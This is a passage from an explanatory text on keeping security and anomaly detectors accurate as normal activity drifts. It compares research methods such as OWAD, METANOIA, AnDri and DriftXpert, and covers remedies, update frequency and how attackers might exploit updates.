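TRANSCENDENT and OWAD removed almost the same number of false alarms, but TRANSCENDENT missed four times as many anomalies as the detector did without an update. The two methods therefore look about equal if you count only false alarms.

OWAD's main practical gain was that it needed fewer labels. Han and colleagues judged that it was enough to label 10 percent of the network traffic, 30 percent of the supercomputer logs and 5 percent of the logins. For the network, this meant labelling 5,000 records once a year. With few labels, some competing methods did worse than if they had not been updated at all. With nearly everything labelled, some competing methods did better than OWAD.

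A Chinese power company also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on devices that monitor its control systems. On one device, false alarms rose from 45 in the first week to 1,678 in the last without an update, but only to 154 with an update in week 9. On another, the last week had 3,103 false alarms without the update and 98 with it. Ordinary changes caused the increases. The first device's number of users had changed greatly, as had its amount of file transfer, and a system update had changed the order in which the second device started its services.

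These reductions are impressive, but the trial could count only false alarms because nobody knew which real attacks, if any, the logs contained. A detector that accepted everything would have raised no false alarms, but it would also have missed any attacks. The supercomputer experiment is better evidence that OWAD can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks.

### Learning continuously without learning attacks

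OWAD relies on a person to keep attacks out of the training data. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this automatically while it learns from a computer's activity every 15 minutes. It tracks how programs, files and network connections affect one another. Every network connection starts with a suspicion score of 1, and every program or file starts with 0. When a program reads from a suspicious source, it takes on most of that source's score. METANOIA stores unusual programs with low scores in a memory that it consults later, so that they cause fewer false alarms. It leaves out suspicious programs, even if it raises no alarm about them.

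On six datasets from simulated attacks, an average of 43 percent of the time windows that METANOIA flagged contained an attack, compared with 33 percent for KAIROS, an earlier system. METANOIA also detected 95 percent of the attack windows, compared with 66 percent for KAIROS. The comparison is less certain because Ying and colleagues had relabelled the data and KAIROS did worse than its developers had reported. A version that learned continuously without METANOIA's protections detected every attack window, but only 1.8 percent of its alarms were real.

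The memory stayed free of attack data in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, the logs did not record one program starting another, so suspicion could not spread properly, and 12 items from the attack entered the memory. METANOIA also learns from more than the memory, because its neural network trains on all the data from the time window. The suspicion scores are based on the assumption that attackers come in over the computer network, so an attack that began with a file already on the computer would start with no suspicion.

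Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, update a detector without a human labeller. Their contrastive method trains a network to give normal traffic similar features that differ from those of attacks. Two parts of the network each compare new traffic with average normal traffic, and the system uses the labels from whichever part better separated normal traffic from attacks in training. A copy of the network then learns from these labels while preserving the similarities that the original network found between pairs of samples.

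The method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected, was up to 11.72 percent higher than OWAD's. But one of the main tests used attack traffic from 2019 with very few harmless examples, so the researchers generated more to balance the data. About 98 percent of the harmless samples were then synthetic. They were designed to resemble the few real ones, so they can't show how the method would handle new kinds of harmless activity.

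Automatic labels have a more basic weakness with new, harmless activity. If the old network misclassifies a new backup program as ransomware, it will label the program as an attack and the new network will learn the same mistake, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. Automatic labels are more useful when familiar activity has changed slightly than when something new has appeared.

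### Activity that comes back

Normal activity can change back, so forgetting earlier behaviour can make a detector less accurate. In the login records that Han and colleagues used, one user account could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A detector that permanently accepted the third week's behaviour would allow too much by the fifth.

AnDri, from Park, Chiang and Milani's *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), stores patterns of normal behaviour and treats a pattern as active if recent data match it often enough. It compares new data only with active patterns, so behaviour that is normal in summer can still count as an anomaly in winter. If no stored pattern is active, AnDri looks for a new one in the recent data and adds it if it occurs often enough and differs from the stored patterns.

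On road traffic, AnDri had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.75 for the best competing method that also worked on live data. Park and colleagues also report that its false-alarm rate was 76 percent lower on average during changes from one normal pattern to another. A new pattern takes time to become active, so its first examples can still cause false alarms. Waiting for a little more data before reporting an anomaly can prevent some of these, if users can tolerate the delay.

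The minimum size of a new pattern also matters, because AnDri accepted short bursts of abnormal rainfall as normal when the minimum was too small. The tests used weather, road traffic and machine data, where nobody was trying to deceive the detector. An attacker might repeat an action until the detector accepted it as a new normal pattern.

DriftXpert, a framework for updating intrusion detectors, is meant for organisations that cannot keep old traffic because of storage costs or privacy. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, describe how it groups traffic by the features a network computes and counts the outliers, which lie unusually far from the centre of their group. It then calculates:

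outlier ratio = share of outliers in recent traffic / share of outliers in earlier traffic

In one group of traffic from a large company, outliers were about 20 times as common in recent samples (1,926 of 10,326) as in earlier ones (39 of 4,265). DriftXpert then trains on labelled recent traffic. To limit forgetting, it keeps the network's first layer fixed, averages the old and new weights, and pulls the new features towards those the old network would produce.

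The company's results show what such an update can gain and lose. The first column is for the same kind of network trained only on earlier traffic:

| | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recent attacks detected | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| False alarms on recent harmless traffic | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Earlier attacks detected | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| False alarms on earlier harmless traffic | 3.3% | 19.9% |

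The update improved everything except the handling of earlier harmless traffic, a fifth of which now set off alarms. A test on recent traffic alone would not have revealed this problem. If more than about 4.5 percent of harmless traffic returned to its earlier form, the update would cause more false alarms than it removed, though its better detection of attacks might still make it worthwhile.

In the same tests, OWAD detected only 5.6 percent of recent attacks, far worse than Han and colleagues' experiments or the comparison by Mousavipour and colleagues would suggest. The gap probably depends on the data and on how each team set up OWAD. Anyone choosing between these methods should therefore test them on their own data and be wary of a ranking from a paper that introduces one of the methods ranked.

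### Choosing a remedy

Retraining is only one of the available remedies, and often a larger one than the problem needs.

| Remedy | Evidence that justifies it | What the detector may then miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores have shifted for all activity, or the base rate or the costs of errors have changed | Any attack that scores between the old and new thresholds |
| Exempt a known source | Staff have confirmed the source and can recognise it reliably | Attacks that come through the source or imitate it |
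| Add a harmless class | There are enough labelled examples, and some sign separates them from attacks | Attacks that resemble the new class |
| Retrain | Many kinds of activity have changed, and the labels are trustworthy | Attacks that the detector has forgotten or learned to accept |
| Revise the threat model | Attackers' abilities have changed, or a sign no longer means what it did | Attacks that the new assumptions rule out |

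Moving the threshold is quick and easy to undo, but it affects everything the detector observes. Suppose the new backup program produces scores between 70 and 80, and so do a fifth of attacks. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 would stop the backup alarms, but the detector would also miss that fifth of attacks on every computer in the company. When Ying and colleagues raised the score that a chain of events needed to count as malicious in their system, METANOIA, a larger share of its alarms were real but it detected fewer attacks.

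An exemption can be much narrower. Staff could exempt the backup program only on one server, between one and three in the morning, when it writes to the company's own storage. The detector would still react to bulk encryption anywhere else. Each condition should be hard for an attacker to satisfy, so a program's name alone is a poor condition. METANOIA uses a standing exemption of this kind to discard events in which programs load libraries from a trusted list. This saves a lot of work but is safe only while nobody can tamper with those libraries.

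Adding a harmless class lets the detector weigh several features instead of ignoring a source. BioWatch similarly added tests that distinguish the tularaemia bacterium from its harmless relatives. This approach works only if the sensors measure something that differs between the harmless activity and an attack.

Retraining suits broad changes that would otherwise require dozens of exemptions. In the network traffic that Han and colleagues studied, UDP, a common way of sending data, accounted for about 1 percent of connections from 2006 to 2010 but more than 85 percent in 2014 and 2015, too broad a change for a short list of exceptions to cover. But retraining can also change the detector's answers on activity unrelated to the original problem, so it needs the most testing of the first four remedies. Withholding a whole kind of harmless activity from the new training data, as in the earlier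 tests, shows whether the retrained detector handles unfamiliar activity better in general or has only learned the latest example.

False alarms alone rarely justify changing the threat model. They show that harmless activity can produce a sign, which lowers the sign's likelihood ratio, but they are not evidence of what attackers can do. Sometimes the likelihood ratio and attackers' abilities change together. Once companies began servicing satellites in orbit, the ability to grip another satellite became more common and a poor sign of hostility. A revised threat model should record both facts. It may well lead to new alarms as well as fewer old ones, and staff should then recheck every exemption and threshold that relied on the old assumptions.

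### How attackers can exploit updates

Every exemption makes the detector less sensitive to some activity, so an attacker who learns of it has a reason to work through the exempt source or imitate it. If a detector learns from whatever it accepted last time, an attacker can also change their behaviour a little before each update, so that no single step looks unusual. Suppose a detector accepts up to 10 percent more outgoing traffic than the week before and then treats that amount as normal. After 25 weekly updates, its limit could be nearly 11 times the original.

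Zha and colleagues name two related risks, although their tests cover only natural changes. Attackers may make hostile traffic look like an ordinary change in harmless traffic, and a poor update may erase the detector's knowledge of old attacks, so that they work again. An attacker could also cause many false alarms and wait for tired staff to loosen the detector.

Trusted labels are the first safeguard. Whoever labels a case needs evidence that the suspected attacker does not control, such as a purchase record for the backup program or a call to the person who installed it. The lack of a complaint is poor evidence that activity was harmless, because a successful attack may also go unnoticed for months. Ying and colleagues inserted attack data into METANOIA's training data and report that it still detected attacks well, but they give no figures. Han and colleagues did not study how deliberate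 attacks or wrong labels affect OWAD, and left both for later work.

Operators should also keep a collection of attacks that they never use for training, and test every new version of the detector on it. These tests expose forgetting and slow retraining, provided the collection includes old methods and grows with each confirmed attack. However, a detector that catches all 300 attacks in a collection could still miss up to 1 percent of similar ones, and the tests reveal little about how well it detects new methods. Operators can catch gradual changes more easily by comparing each version with a fixed reference from a year or more ago, as well as with the previous version. In the traffic example, the weekly comparison would show a 10 percent rise each time, while the yearly one would show an elevenfold increase.

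An exemption needs an expiry date because the reason for it may disappear. If the company replaces its backup program, an attacker could still use the old exemption to avoid detection, even though no harmless activity needs it. Staff should review an exemption shortly before it expires, since letting it lapse by accident would bring back all the false alarms at once.

When someone asks for a looser detector, a second person who is responsible for missed attacks should approve the change, because the staff who answer false alarms know most about them but also have the strongest reason to want them gone. The approver needs to see how the looser detector performs on the stored attacks as well as how far it reduces alarms. Separate approval takes time, which is a drawback when a flood of false alarms is already hiding attacks, but a temporary exemption of a day or two can cover the delay.

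### How often to update

The case for frequent updating is strongest where new patterns appear quickly and soon vanish. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) argue for it in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, which covers detectors of COVID-19 misinformation. A false story can spread widely within weeks and then give way to another, so if developers wait for the data to settle before updating a detector, each story will have faded by the time they add it. Suprem and colleagues divided 25 months of Twitter posts into monthly sets and aimed to have people label about 400 posts from each. They also tried starting a new set whenever a day's posts differed enough from the previous day's.

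Suprem and colleagues use Google Flu Trends as an example of updating too little. The service estimated flu activity from internet searches, with over 90 percent accuracy when it began in 2008. It later made errors of more than 100 percent, which they attribute to fixed training data and an updating procedure that ignored new search terms. As an example of the opposite failure, they mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned slurs from its conversations with hostile users.

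Delaying an update can also make it less effective. In the supercomputer logs, OWAD scored about 0.65 out of 1 at the third check when it had updated at the first check, but less than 0.45 when it had waited until the second. Han and colleagues suggest that a larger shift is harder to recover from. The result comes from one irregular dataset, but it is a good reason to check for shifts often, even if most checks lead to no update.

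Missile warning differs in almost every respect, since engineers have no real attacks to test a new version on and an error could be irreversible. Every update also weakens the evidence that the system is safe. The hypothetical warning system described earlier needed three years of traffic without a false alarm to support an error rate of one in a million. If its engineers changed it every month, each version would handle only about 83,000 tracks, and a month without a false alarm would support a rate of no better than about 1 in 28,000. Replaying recorded tracks would add evidence about familiar activity, but not about new kinds of activity.

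Staff also need time to learn how a new version behaves. The alarms of May 1967 and September 1983 both came soon after staff had received a new or upgraded warning system. Neither case proves that the change caused the alarm, but staff have little experience for judging which of a new system's alarms to doubt.

Leaving a detector unchanged is also risky, because normal activity keeps changing. A warning system that was never updated would judge new kinds of rockets and satellites by what it learned from old ones, and its test results would slowly stop reflecting how it performs on current traffic. Where errors are catastrophic, it makes sense to update the information about harmless activity quickly and the rule for declaring an attack slowly. Staff can add a launch notice or a satellite's new orbit within minutes, check it against other sources and remove it if it is wrong. A change to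 the rule for reporting an attack to national leaders deserves months of testing.

During those months, the new version can run beside the old one with its alarms turned off. Staff can then examine every case on which the two disagree and find out which was right. They will learn a good deal about false alarms but almost nothing about missed attacks, because a real attack is unlikely to occur during the trial. They therefore also have to run both versions on simulated attacks.
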